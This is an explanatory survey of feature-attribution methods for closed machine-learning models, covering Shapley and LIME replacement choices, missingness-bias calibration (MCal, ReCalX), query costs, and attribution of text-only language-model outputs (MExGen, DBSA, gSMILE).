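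To show that this matters, they trained a network to predict high incomes from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to a person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Independent replacement gave sex a score of zero in the new network, as if the problem had gone, but the two networks had similar conditional scores.

Frye and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the correct explanation. Each example had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, except that in outliers the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model identified every outlier, and an explanation counted as wrong unless those five features had the five highest scores. With independent replacement, a quarter of explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because mixing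 features from different examples created new outliers. Far fewer explanations were wrong with conditional replacement.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change. When simulated applicants changed their highest-ranked features to the average, the bank model's estimate of their risk fell much more if the ranking came from independent replacement. A biologist is less interested in a particular model than in the relationships in the data. In data where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, conditional replacement found more of the 40. On health records, conditional replacement also gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, because it correlates with waist size and other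 inputs.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement the "indirect influence" debate, and notes that credit for an unused feature can be desirable to someone looking for indirect influence. An auditor who suspects that postcodes stand in for race would want this. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value to show both the model's own behaviour and the effect of dependent features. In model A, the swelling would score 0 from the model and 0.25 from its correlation with the tumour.

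Most users want to know what the model responds to, and independent replacement shows this better than conditional filling as long as the altered inputs stay realistic. They often do. For example, a researcher can change only the name or the price in a letter and still have a normal letter. But if random words are put in the middle of a sentence, the score also includes the model's reaction to nonsense. Conditional filling avoids this, but its scores show which words carry the information, including some that the model may ignore.

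### The filler's own biases

If hidden features are filled in from their exact distribution given the visible ones, the model's average score over many inputs stays the same however many features are hidden, as it would with correct probabilities for masked inputs. A perfect filler would therefore remove any average drift towards a class. Real fillers only approximate this distribution, and their errors carry directly into Shapley value and LIME explanations.

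A filler trained only on healthy brains would draw healthy tissue in every gap. In the three-patch scan, the visible patches are worth 4, −1 and 0, and healthy tissue is worth −1. The Shapley values would then be 5, 0 and 1, the same wrong values that black squares produced, even though every masked scan would look real. They correctly compare each patch with healthy tissue but are misleading if read any other way. If the average score on filled inputs differs clearly from the average on complete ones, the filler is biased. Similar averages are weaker evidence that it is unbiased, because errors can cancel out.

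Published results also show that the filler's training affects the scores. Kim and colleagues found that "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631 in reviews where neither word should have had much effect on the classification. When they trained the filler, BERT, further on film reviews and left the classifier unchanged, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321.

Fillers can also copy evidence into the masked area. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid the background and left the bird, their inpainter drew feathers and beaks around it. These new bird parts help keep the classifier's score for the bird high, which makes the background look less important than it may be. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) criticises generative fills for constraining the explanation too strongly. It instead uses knockoffs, synthetic features that imitate the correlations among the real ones. Chang and colleagues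 accept that the filler limits how good the explanation can be, but expect better generative models to ease this limit.

### Counting the queries

Averaging requires one query for each substitute. The table gives approximate query totals for a review of 20 tokens, the typical length in Pham and colleagues' film data, excluding the single query for the intact text.

| Method | Versions per mask | Queries |
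|---|---|---|
| Delete each token in turn | 1 | 20 |
| Input marginalisation, ten likeliest words | 10 | 200 |
| Input marginalisation, words above 0.1% probability | 33 on average | 660 |
| Input marginalisation, words above 0.001% | 791 on average | 15,820 |
| Input marginalisation, BERT's whole vocabulary | 30,522 | 610,440 |
| LIME with 1,000 masks, one fill each | 1 | 1,000 |
| LIME with 1,000 masks, ten fills each | 10 | 10,000 |

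Long lists of substitutes are unnecessary. In Kim and colleagues' tests, scores from the 33 likeliest substitutes had a correlation of 0.993 with those from the whole vocabulary, and Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusions with ten. But when a mask hides several words, even short lists produce too many combinations to test, since ten candidates for each of ten gaps make ten billion sentences. The researcher then has to sample sets of words that fill all the gaps at once. Using one set per mask takes no more queries than using a placeholder.

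Frye and colleagues describe a cheaper route for anyone with a large collection of real inputs. They query the model on complete inputs only, then train a surrogate, a second model that sees masked copies and predicts the original's scores. Minimising the squared error leads the surrogate $g$ towards the conditional average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\bigl|f(x) - g(x_S)\bigr|^2$$

With a surrogate, the closed model never receives a masked input, and trying more masks requires no further API calls. On images of handwritten digits, this error was 0.012 for the surrogate, compared with 0.026 for a generative filler and 0.045 for independent replacement. On a small survey of drug use, the surrogate's error was 0.0441, close to the lowest possible error of 0.0436, which Frye and colleagues could calculate for that dataset. A surrogate has to be retrained for each model it explains, while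 a filler trained once on the data can be used with all of them.

Running the filler locally adds computing time but no API charges. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor and 1.5 seconds on ordinary processors, so 1,000 masks would take about 3 minutes and 25 minutes, respectively. If the filler is itself a closed model, its requests cost money too.

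## Can the model's outputs be corrected afterwards?

A user of a closed model can also leave the masked inputs as they are and adjust the model's scores before passing them to LIME or Kernel SHAP. Sridhar and colleagues propose one such correction, MCal. It takes seconds to fit, and on seven of their eight datasets it reduced missingness bias more than retraining did. However, it requires a score for every class and can leave some errors in an explanation uncorrected.

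### How MCal works

MCal puts a small function, the calibrator, between the model and the attribution method. If $z$ is the list of logits that the model gives its $m$ classes, the calibrator returns

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The matrix $W$ makes each corrected logit a weighted sum of all the original ones, and the vector $b$ adds a fixed amount to each class. Together they contain $m^2 + m$ numbers, which is 6 for two classes, 20 for four and about a million for 1,000.

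Fitting them doesn't require labelled data. The user

1. queries the model on a collection of ordinary inputs and records the class it predicts for each;
2. masks random features of each input at a chosen mask rate, queries the model again and records the logits;
3. searches for the $W$ and $b$ that best predict the recorded classes from the recorded logits;
4. repeats the last two steps for other mask rates.

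The search minimises the cross-entropy between the corrected prediction for the masked input $x'$ and the class $\hat y(x)$ that the model predicted for the intact input $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(W, b) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \mathrm{softmax}(W f(x') + b)_{\hat y(x)}\bigr]$$

In one of the team's illustrations, a model gives a masked scan a 30% probability of "tumour", although "tumour" should be the predicted class. That scan adds $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$ to the loss. The calibrator raises the probability to 60%, which reduces the scan's contribution to 0.51.

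The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Sridhar and colleagues ran 5,000 steps each time, and in their timing tests every run finished within five seconds.

The bias varies with the mask rate, so the paper recommends a separate calibrator for each rate. Its experiments used 16 rates for images, from 0 to 15/16, and ten for text and tables, from 0% to 90%. When LIME or Kernel SHAP submits a masked input, the user corrects the model's output with the calibrator for the closest rate. Fitting calibrators for 16 rates on 1,000 inputs takes 16,000 queries, but they can be reused for every later explanation of that model on similar data.

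### Temperature, Platt and matrix scaling

The formula $Wz + b$, called matrix scaling, comes from research on calibration. It is usually used to make a model's confidence match its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compares it with simpler corrections.

| Correction | Corrected scores | Numbers to fit | Can change the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
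| Temperature scaling | $z/T$, with $T > 0$ | 1 | No |
| Platt scaling, for two classes | $as + b$, where $s$ is the gap between the logits | 2 | Yes |
| Vector scaling | $Wz + b$, with $W$ diagonal | $2m$ | Yes |
| Matrix scaling | $Wz + b$ | $m^2 + m$ | Yes |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest and the predicted class never changes. The measure of missingness bias counts only predicted classes, so temperature scaling can't reduce it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that keeps every prediction. A linear correction that reduces this bias must therefore be able to change the model's predictions.

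Temperature scaling, the simplest method, often works best for ordinary calibration. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the average gap between one network's confidence and its accuracy was 16.5 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 1.3 points, while matrix scaling increased it to 25.5 because it overfit its 10,100 parameters to a small sample. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, matrix scaling failed to converge.

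MCal has the same weakness. For models with many classes, Sridhar and colleagues suggest a diagonal $W$ or a penalty on large weights. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) apply temperature scaling first, then penalise the offsets, the diagonal weights and the remaining weights separately. They relax the penalties as the amount of data grows, so with little data the result stays close to temperature scaling. They designed this for ordinary calibration, but the same penalties could be added to MCal's loss.

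### Results on eight medical datasets

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on three kinds of data:

- **Images:** brain scans in four classes, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis), all with a vision transformer.
- **Text:** two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model.
- **Tables:** clinical data from PhysioNet, breast cancer measurements and fetal heart-rate recordings (CTG), with XGBoost.

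Sridhar and colleagues masked images with black patches, text with a placeholder word and tables with column averages. As alternatives to MCal, they tried other replacements for the masked features, fine-tuned each model on inputs with about half the features masked, and used attention masks or XGBoost's support for empty cells. The table gives their results in nats, where lower values are better.

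| Dataset | Uncorrected | Other replacement | Retraining | Skipping features | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.0009 |
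| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.781 | 0.113 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |
| CTG | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.0034 |

MCal reduced the bias at least fifteenfold on every dataset. Retraining left less than a tenth as much bias as MCal on the brain scans and did almost as well as MCal on PhysioNet.

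MCal had one advantage in the comparison because it used a separate calibrator for each mask rate, while retraining produced one model for all rates. A single calibrator typically did worse than retraining. When the team trained both for longer on the tabular datasets, neither was consistently better.

Small differences in the table mean little. For tabular data, the uncorrected model and the "other replacement" both use column averages, so their results should match, but on the breast cancer data they are 0.102 and 0.144. Temperature scaling should leave every result unchanged, and it does for the three tabular datasets. On MedMCQA, however, the bias rises from 0.189 to 0.781, which scaling with a positive temperature can't cause. The fitted temperature may have become negative, which would reverse the order of the answers.

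The full matrix may not be the reason for MCal's success. With two classes, the corrected probabilities depend only on the gap between the corrected logits:

$$(W_{11} - W_{21})\,z_1 + (W_{12} - W_{22})\,z_2 + (b_1 - b_2)$$

Vector scaling gives $W_{11}z_1 - W_{22}z_2 + (b_1 - b_2)$, which can produce exactly the same gaps. Yet on the breast cancer data, where the classes are malignant and benign, vector scaling left a bias of 0.108 and MCal left almost none. The difference must come from how the researchers fitted the two corrections. They may have fitted vector scaling in the usual way, on intact inputs. If so, fitting it on masked inputs might make it do as well as MCal with far fewer parameters.

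A low bias also doesn't show that the corrected predictions are any good. In a two-class problem with evenly split predictions, an offset that puts half of the masked inputs in each class would bring the measured bias to zero, even if the scores were random noise and the predictions worthless. The accuracy results rule out this extreme on the brain scans, MedQA and PhysioNet, where the corrected models were about as accurate as the originals, or more accurate, at every mask rate.

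### Do the explanations improve?

Sridhar and colleagues tested explanation quality on only one dataset, the brain scans, and with a single calibrator for all mask rates. They ranked the patches with LIME and SHAP, with and without MCal, and measured sufficiency, which is the drop in the predicted class's score when only the $k$ highest-ranked patches remain visible. A small drop means those patches are enough to support the prediction. MCal made the drop smaller for both methods.

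MCal also lowered sensitivity, the drop in score when the highest-ranked patches are hidden. The team takes this to mean the model is more robust. If sensitivity were used to test the explanation, though, a lower value would be a bad sign, because hiding truly important patches should lower the score a lot.

Sufficiency and sensitivity also depend on the scale of the scores. If a calibrator only halved every logit, the rankings would stay the same, but both measures would halve when calculated from the corrected logits. So these results don't establish that MCal improved the rankings. Scoring both sets of rankings on the same model would be a fairer test.

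The remaining evidence is individual examples. In selected brain scans, LIME gave less weight to patches at the border after calibration. The team also explained GPT-4o mini's answer to a MedQA question about cancer drugs. After calibration, "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs, gained importance, while the anatomical term "suprapubic" became less dominant. The researchers say that medical experts need to review this result and that its faithfulness needs further testing. So far it shows only that the explanation became more plausible.

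### What a correction does to an attribution

Shapley values are linear in the model's scores, so the effect of a calibrator on them can be calculated exactly. Let $\phi_i$ list feature $i$'s Shapley values, one for each class's logit, and let $w_S$ be the usual Shapley weights. If the same calibrator handles every mask, the corrected values are

$$\tilde\phi_i = \sum_S w_S\bigl[(Wz_{S \cup \{i\}} + b) - (Wz_S + b)\bigr] = W\phi_i$$

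The offset $b$ can change which class the model predicts for a masked input, but it cancels out of the Shapley values for logits. The matrix $W$ does affect these values because it mixes the classes, so a patch that supported one type of tumour can receive credit for supporting another.

In the three-patch scan with drift, each black patch lowers the tumour score by 1, so the Shapley values are 5, 0 and 1 instead of 4, −1 and 0. Revealing patch 2 never changes the distorted score, because the patch's own effect of −1 cancels the gain of 1 from having one fewer black patch. Any correction that applies a single function to that score therefore still gives patch 2 a value of 0, even if the function is a neural network or we explain probabilities instead of scores. The correction has to depend on how many patches are hidden.

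| Change to the distorted scores | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 2 to every score | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Divide every score by 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Add 1 for each hidden patch | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Set the empty scan's score to 0 and change nothing else | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Divide by 2 with two patches hidden; set the empty scan's score to 0 | 3.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Add 1 for each hidden patch, then double the intact scan's score | 5 | 0 | 1 |

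Adding 1 for each hidden patch corrects all eight scores, but correcting only the empty scan's score gives the same attribution. The empty scan enters each patch's Shapley value once, with a weight of 1/3, so raising its score from −3 to 0 lowers every value by 1. If the drift depends only on the number of hidden features, the only extra information needed is the score the model should give when every feature is hidden. A natural choice is the score that matches the class shares on intact inputs, which is 0 for an even split.

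*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes a similar correction for GPT-3, queried through OpenAI's API. The researchers gave the model content-free inputs, such as "N/A", to measure its bias towards each answer. In one film-review prompt, "N/A" received a 61.8% probability of being positive. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free input raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points across their tasks. But they applied the same correction to every input, and on the logit scale this would cancel out of Shapley values. For an attribution, the user would have to correct the empty input separately.

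Mask-rate calibrators can't repair drift that depends on which features are hidden. Suppose again that hiding patch 3 lowers the score by 5 and hiding the others causes no drift. With one patch hidden, the distorted scores are −1, 4 and −2, and the correct scores are −1, 4 and 3. No single slope and offset for that mask rate can turn the first set into the second.

### What the fitting guarantees

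Convexity guarantees that fitting MCal can reach the lowest possible training loss, but not that this gives the least bias or the most faithful explanations. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the loss differs from the bias measure, which they couldn't minimise directly because it counts predicted classes and so has no useful gradient.

The loss does provide one useful guarantee. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each offset $b_c$ is zero, which gives

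$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde p_c(x')\bigr] = \Pr\bigl[\hat y(x) = c\bigr]$$

On the fitting data, the average corrected probability of each class equals the share of intact inputs for which the model predicts that class. Using a separate calibrator for each mask rate therefore removes the average drift in probability at every rate.

A calibrator can satisfy this equation and still be useless for explanation. For example, it could ignore the masked input and always return the class shares, say 50/50. If the intact three-patch scan kept its score of 3, every patch would then have a Shapley value of 1, whether it showed the tumour or irrelevant tissue. Fitting the calibrator avoids this as long as the masked logits still help to predict the original class.

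The best $W$ and $b$ are also not unique. As Berta and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Adding the same row vector to every row of $W$ therefore leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes the Shapley values for an individual logit. Explaining the difference between two corrected logits avoids this ambiguity.

At a mask rate of zero, there may be no best solution. The input is intact and the target is the class the model already ranks first, so larger scores always reduce the loss. A score of 3 gives a loss of 0.049, and a score of 6 gives 0.002. The calibrator for intact inputs will therefore keep inflating the scores until the fitting stops. The last row of the table shows the possible damage. Doubling only the intact scan's score brings back the wrong values 5, 0 and 1, even though the other seven scores are right.

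Leaving the model's outputs for intact inputs uncorrected avoids this error. Another option, not yet tested for MCal, is to replace the predicted class in the loss with the model's full probabilities for the intact input. The loss would still be convex, and the best calibrator for intact inputs would leave the outputs unchanged.

The choice of target causes another problem, because hiding evidence should sometimes change the prediction. Suppose the model labelled 100 intact scans "tumour", and after masking they all have the same mask rate and the same logits. In 60 of them the tumour is still visible, and the black patches have wrongly lowered the score. In the other 40 the mask covers the tumour, so the score should be lower. Because the mask rate and logits are the same, the calibrator pushes all 100 towards "tumour". For the 40 scans, the corrected explanation would then understate how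 much the model relied on the tumour.

### A separate temperature for each mask rate

Decker and colleagues designed ReCalX to correct a model's confidence rather than its drift towards particular classes. It divides mask rates into equal ranges and fits a temperature for each one. Temperature scaling keeps the model's ranking of the classes on every input, which the team considers necessary for explaining the original model, but this also means that ReCalX can't reduce a bias measured by predicted classes.

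For each dataset, they used 200 labelled inputs and made ten masked copies of each input at every mask rate. The table shows the worst calibration error at any mask rate, before and after correction, for image classifiers given images with blacked-out regions.

| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature, fitted on intact images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
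| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling increased the worst error for the vision transformer. ReCalX reduced the worst error for all four models and for two types of network on four tabular datasets, although the reductions on the tabular datasets ranged from 7% to 92%. A few hundred inputs gave most of the benefit, and using more than ten ranges added little.

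ReCalX never changes the top class, but it can change an attribution because it divides the scores by different amounts at different mask rates. In the invented case in the sixth row of the three-patch table, two temperatures change the values from 5, 0 and 1 to 3.25, −0.5 and 0.25. Patch 2 now correctly counts against the tumour, but the irrelevant patch still gets some credit.

Decker and colleagues also tested explanations more widely than Sridhar and colleagues. On the Electricity dataset, they removed the three features that Shapley values ranked highest and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% with the corrected ranking and by 24% with the original one, which suggests that the corrected ranking found more informative features. Results on their other tabular datasets also favored the corrected ranking. Like ROAR, though, this test measures the data more directly than it measures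 the original model.

Explanations also became more stable. The team made tiny changes to 200 ImageNet photographs and measured how much the attributions changed. With LIME and black fills, the average change fell from 1.50 to 1.16 for the vision transformer and from 1.17 to 0.95 for DenseNet-121. Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time became more stable on all four models.

ReCalX needs true labels, while MCal uses the model's own predictions and so works with unlabelled inputs. MCal's target also seems more suitable for explaining a closed model. A correction fitted to true labels adjusts the model's confidence to match how often it is right, which may be irrelevant to someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer.

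### When the API returns no logits

Sridhar and colleagues list MCal's need for logits as a limitation and note that some APIs don't provide them. The model's text output can be enough to identify the class predicted for the intact input, but the calibrator needs a score for each class on every masked input.

Log probabilities can replace logits if the API returns them for all the possible answers. For temperature scaling, Mattei and Loureiro show that the two give identical results. For MCal, the user can subtract the average log probability from each log probability. This gives the same numbers as subtracting the average logit from each logit, because within a query every log probability differs from its logit by the same amount. A question with four options needs only four log probabilities per query. However, if masking makes one option too unlikely to appear in the API's short list,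 the user has to guess its score or discard the query.

When a probability is rounded to 0, its logarithm is negative infinity, which Berta and colleagues' software replaces with about −90. If an API rounds 5% to 0, the log probability becomes about −90 instead of −3, and a few such values could dominate the fit.

With an API that returns only text, a user could ask the same question repeatedly and convert the answer frequencies into scores. If "tumour" comes up $k$ times in $n$ two-class answers, a common estimate of the score is

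$$\log\frac{k + 0.5}{n - k + 0.5}$$

The added halves keep the score finite. If 17 of 20 answers are "tumour", the score is 1.6, and if none are, it is −3.7. The user could then fit MCal to these estimates, using the most frequent answer to the intact input as the target.

MCal has not been tested on sampled frequencies, and Sridhar and colleagues leave correction without logits to future work. Two related studies show that calibrators can work with such frequencies, but for a different purpose. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) uses isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, to turn the frequencies of sampled answers into estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct. A step function would suit attribution poorly because two masked inputs with different frequencies could fall on the same step and get the same score.

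The second study, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), applied Platt scaling to the whole-number confidence score that each model stated along with its answer letter. The fitted slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task, so the correction kept the scores in the same order. Getting a stated confidence requires only one query per masked input, but the number may not reflect how often the model would give that answer.

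If scores are estimated by sampling, fitting MCal on 1,000 inputs at ten mask rates, using 20 answers per masked input, would take 200,000 queries. Random error in the estimated scores would also tend to make the fitted weights too small, as noise in the explanatory variables usually does in a regression. The corrected scores would then respond too weakly to the masks, making the attributions too small.

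## What can be attributed when the API returns only text?

When an API returns only text, LIME and Kernel SHAP have no numeric output to explain. The same prompt can also produce different answers, so an answer that changes after masking may have changed by chance.

### Turning text into a number

Methods usually solve the first problem with a scoring function, a rule that turns generated text into one number. If the model's answer is a label, the function can simply return 1 for "tumour" and 0 for anything else. For longer answers, most methods save the answer to the intact prompt and score every later answer by its similarity to the saved one.

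Suppose a model reads a patient's letter and writes "The scan shows a tumour". A researcher masks two of the letter's sentences, one at a time, and compares each new answer with the original in two ways. The first is word overlap, which is the number of words the two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The second uses a judge, another language model that decides whether the two answers give the same diagnosis.

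| Masked | New answer | Word overlap | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The scan shows a tumour | 1.00 | 1 |
| Sentence 1 | The scan shows no tumour | 0.67 | 0 |
| Sentence 2 | A tumour is visible | 0.29 | 1 |

By word overlap, sentence 2 matters about twice as much as sentence 1, with a drop of 0.71 against 0.33. By the judge's scores, only sentence 1 matters. The results differ because word overlap measures changes in the model's wording, while the judge's scores measure changes in its diagnosis. An attribution of generated text therefore means little unless the scoring function is reported with it. A judge can also make mistakes, which then affect the attribution.

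Embedding similarity is a common compromise. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two lists. PIZZA, an open-source attribution library from the research company Leap, can score answers this way. However, embeddings often capture a text's topic better than its claim, so "a tumour" and "no tumour" may score as similar.

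Similarity scores also can't reveal evidence against an answer if the prompt always produces that answer. The saved answer already has the highest possible cosine similarity to itself, so hiding one sentence of the prompt can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. In the three-patch scan, patch 2 counted against the tumour. A model that returns only text would write "tumour" with or without that patch, so masking it alone would give it a score of 0. Finding evidence against an answer requires a score that can still rise, such as the share of repeated answers that say "tumour".

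### MExGen

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares six scoring functions as part of its MExGen method. Only one of them needs scores from the model itself.

| Scoring function | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log probability of the saved answer's tokens, given the masked prompt |
| Sim | Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers |
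| BERT | How well the individual tokens of the two answers match, using embeddings that reflect context |
| BART | How probable a second language model finds the saved answer, given the new one |
| SUMM | Nearly the same as BART, with a summarisation model |
| Log NLI | The odds that each answer implies the other, according to a model trained to judge implication |

MExGen was designed for long inputs, and it works from coarse to fine:

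1. It splits the text into large units, such as sentences, and computes an attribution for each.
2. It selects the few units with the highest scores.
3. It splits only those units into phrases or words, keeps the rest whole, and computes the attributions again.

For a letter of 30 sentences with 20 words each, hiding each word in turn takes 600 queries, while hiding each sentence in turn takes 30. If the researcher then splits the top three sentences into words, the second round hides 60 words and 27 whole sentences one at a time, for a total of 117 queries over both rounds.

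With this simplest version, leave-one-out, two sentences that contain the same evidence both score 0, because hiding either one changes nothing. MExGen then never scores their smaller parts. Two other versions hide several units together. C-LIME fits a linear model as LIME does, but typically uses only five or ten masks per unit and hides at most two or three units at once. L-SHAP applies a Shapley-style average to each unit and its nearest neighbours, so it can still miss duplicates that are far apart.

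Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summaries of news articles and on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed the highest-ranked parts of each text until a fifth of the tokens were gone, and plotted how far the answer's score fell as they did so. A larger area under this curve means a better ranking. On the questions, with Llama-3-8B behind a text-only API, the three versions of MExGen scored 57.0 (L-SHAP), 56.4 (C-LIME) and 54.9 (leave-one-out). PartitionSHAP, an existing method for long texts, scored 38.5 with at least as many queries. MExGen did best in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and leave-one-out never scored far below the other two versions.

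The choice of scoring function made a larger difference. In one comparison on news summaries, rankings correlated at 0.95 between BART and SUMM and at 0.91 between Sim and BERT, but no higher than 0.58 between Log Prob and any of the five text-only functions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend Log Prob where the API allows it and found BERT to be among the closest substitutes.

They also showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners. 57% thought BERT explained the summary better, and 35% thought Log Prob did. The team concludes that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. But the practitioners could judge only whether the explanations were plausible, not whether they were faithful to the model. The rankings differ so much that the two functions are probably explaining different things.

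### How many answers are enough?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoided the second problem by setting their models to choose the most probable token at every step, which should give each prompt a single answer. Many current APIs no longer accept the temperature setting this requires, so researchers using them have to send the same prompt repeatedly.

If a model gives an answer with probability $p$, and a researcher collects $n$ answers to each of two prompts, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of

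$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

provided that the true shares are about equal. For an answer that appears half the time, a standard error of 0.025 requires $n = 2 \times 0.25 / 0.025^2 = 800$ answers per prompt. The table gives the number of answers per prompt for other cases.

| How often the answer appears | Standard error 0.05 | Standard error 0.025 | Standard error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 800 | 5,000 |
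| 90% | 72 | 288 | 1,800 |
| 99% | 8 | 32 | 198 |

If masking a sentence really lowers the share by 5 points, the observed difference will exceed two standard errors only about half the time, even with 800 answers.

The total number of queries depends on the method. Hiding each of 20 sentences in turn at this precision takes 16,800 queries across 21 prompts, including the intact one. A regression needs far fewer because every query provides information about every sentence. If each mask hides each sentence with a probability of 50%, and the researcher queries the model once per mask, 1,600 queries give about 800 answers with any given sentence and 800 without it. All 20 coefficients then have a standard error of about 0.025. However, each coefficient describes a sentence's effect when about half the others are missing, and missingness bias tends to be worst in heavily masked text.

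Random answers can also stop Shapley values from adding up to the difference between the scores of the full and the empty prompt. The formula uses the score of each partly masked input several times, with a plus sign in some places and a minus sign in others. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that these terms no longer cancel if the software queries the model afresh each time. They propose storing the first result for each mask and reusing it, which also reduces the number of evaluations for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024.

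Storing results makes the values add up exactly, but they can still be inaccurate. Each stored result may be a single random answer, so an irrelevant sentence can get a positive or negative score by chance. Because the values always add up, checking the total no longer helps detect this noise. Averaging several answers before storing the result reduces the error.

### Comparing whole distributions

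Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, build repeated sampling into the attribution itself. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), replaces each word with a few close neighbours, which they obtained by asking GPT-4 for synonyms. By default, their code collects 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to each changed prompt. It turns all the answers into embeddings and computes the energy distance between the two groups:

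$$E = 2A - B - C$$

Here $A$ is the average distance between an answer from one group and an answer from the other, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances between answers within each group. $E$ is close to zero if answers from different groups are, on average, no farther apart than answers from the same group.

A permutation test then checks whether the distance could be due to chance. The software shuffles all the answers into two random groups 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the two groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. DBSA averages the distances and p-values over a word's neighbours.

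The test is necessary because samples of 40 answers are noisy. Suppose the model gives only two different answers, at a distance of 1 from each other, and gives the first with probability $p$ for the original prompt and $q$ for the changed one. The energy distance is then $2(p-q)^2$, so a change from 50% to 40% gives 0.02. But with 40 answers per prompt, even two identical prompts have an average measured distance of 0.025, because the observed shares differ by chance. The standard error of the difference between the shares is 11 percentage points, so only changes of about 22 points or more stand out.

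Averaging p-values also makes the test conservative. If one synonym has a very strong effect and two have none, their p-values might be 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the average of 0.33 looks like no effect.

Unlike LIME, DBSA measures how sensitive the answer is to the choice of word. Replacing "tumour" with "neoplasm" leaves the evidence in place, so even a model that relies heavily on "tumour" should give the same answer, and the word should get a low score. The scores are useful to an auditor, and the changed prompts remain close to natural text, but the scores don't show which words the model used as evidence.

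Rauba and colleagues mostly give examples, because they found no existing benchmark for the task. For a software contract, the most influential words included "agreement" and "California". In a clinical note, none of the top five words had a statistically significant effect. They compared seven models on the clinical note and found little agreement about which words mattered. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and no pair of models exceeded 0.44.

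They interpret the low correlations between models as evidence that DBSA detects real differences, but noise could also produce them. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stabilized as they collected more answers, which counts against noise as the only explanation. Comparing two separate runs on the same model would be a more direct check.

### gSMILE

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to LIME. gSMILE changes or removes words in the prompt, collects the new answers and measures the Wasserstein distance between each one and the original answer. This is the least total distance that the words of one answer would have to move, in an embedding space, to become the words of the other. A regression then predicts this distance from which prompt words were kept, giving more weight to prompts closer in meaning to the original.

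The method also tests each distance for statistical significance and drops prompts whose answers didn't clearly change. This filter is questionable, because those prompts are the evidence that a hidden word did not matter. Without them, the regression is fitted mainly to masks that had an effect.

Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1. In ten prompts, they marked the keywords that ought to matter and checked whether gSMILE ranked them above the other words. On a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect, Claude 2.1 scored 0.88 and the other two scored 0.84. These scores measure plausibility, since the researchers chose the keywords themselves.

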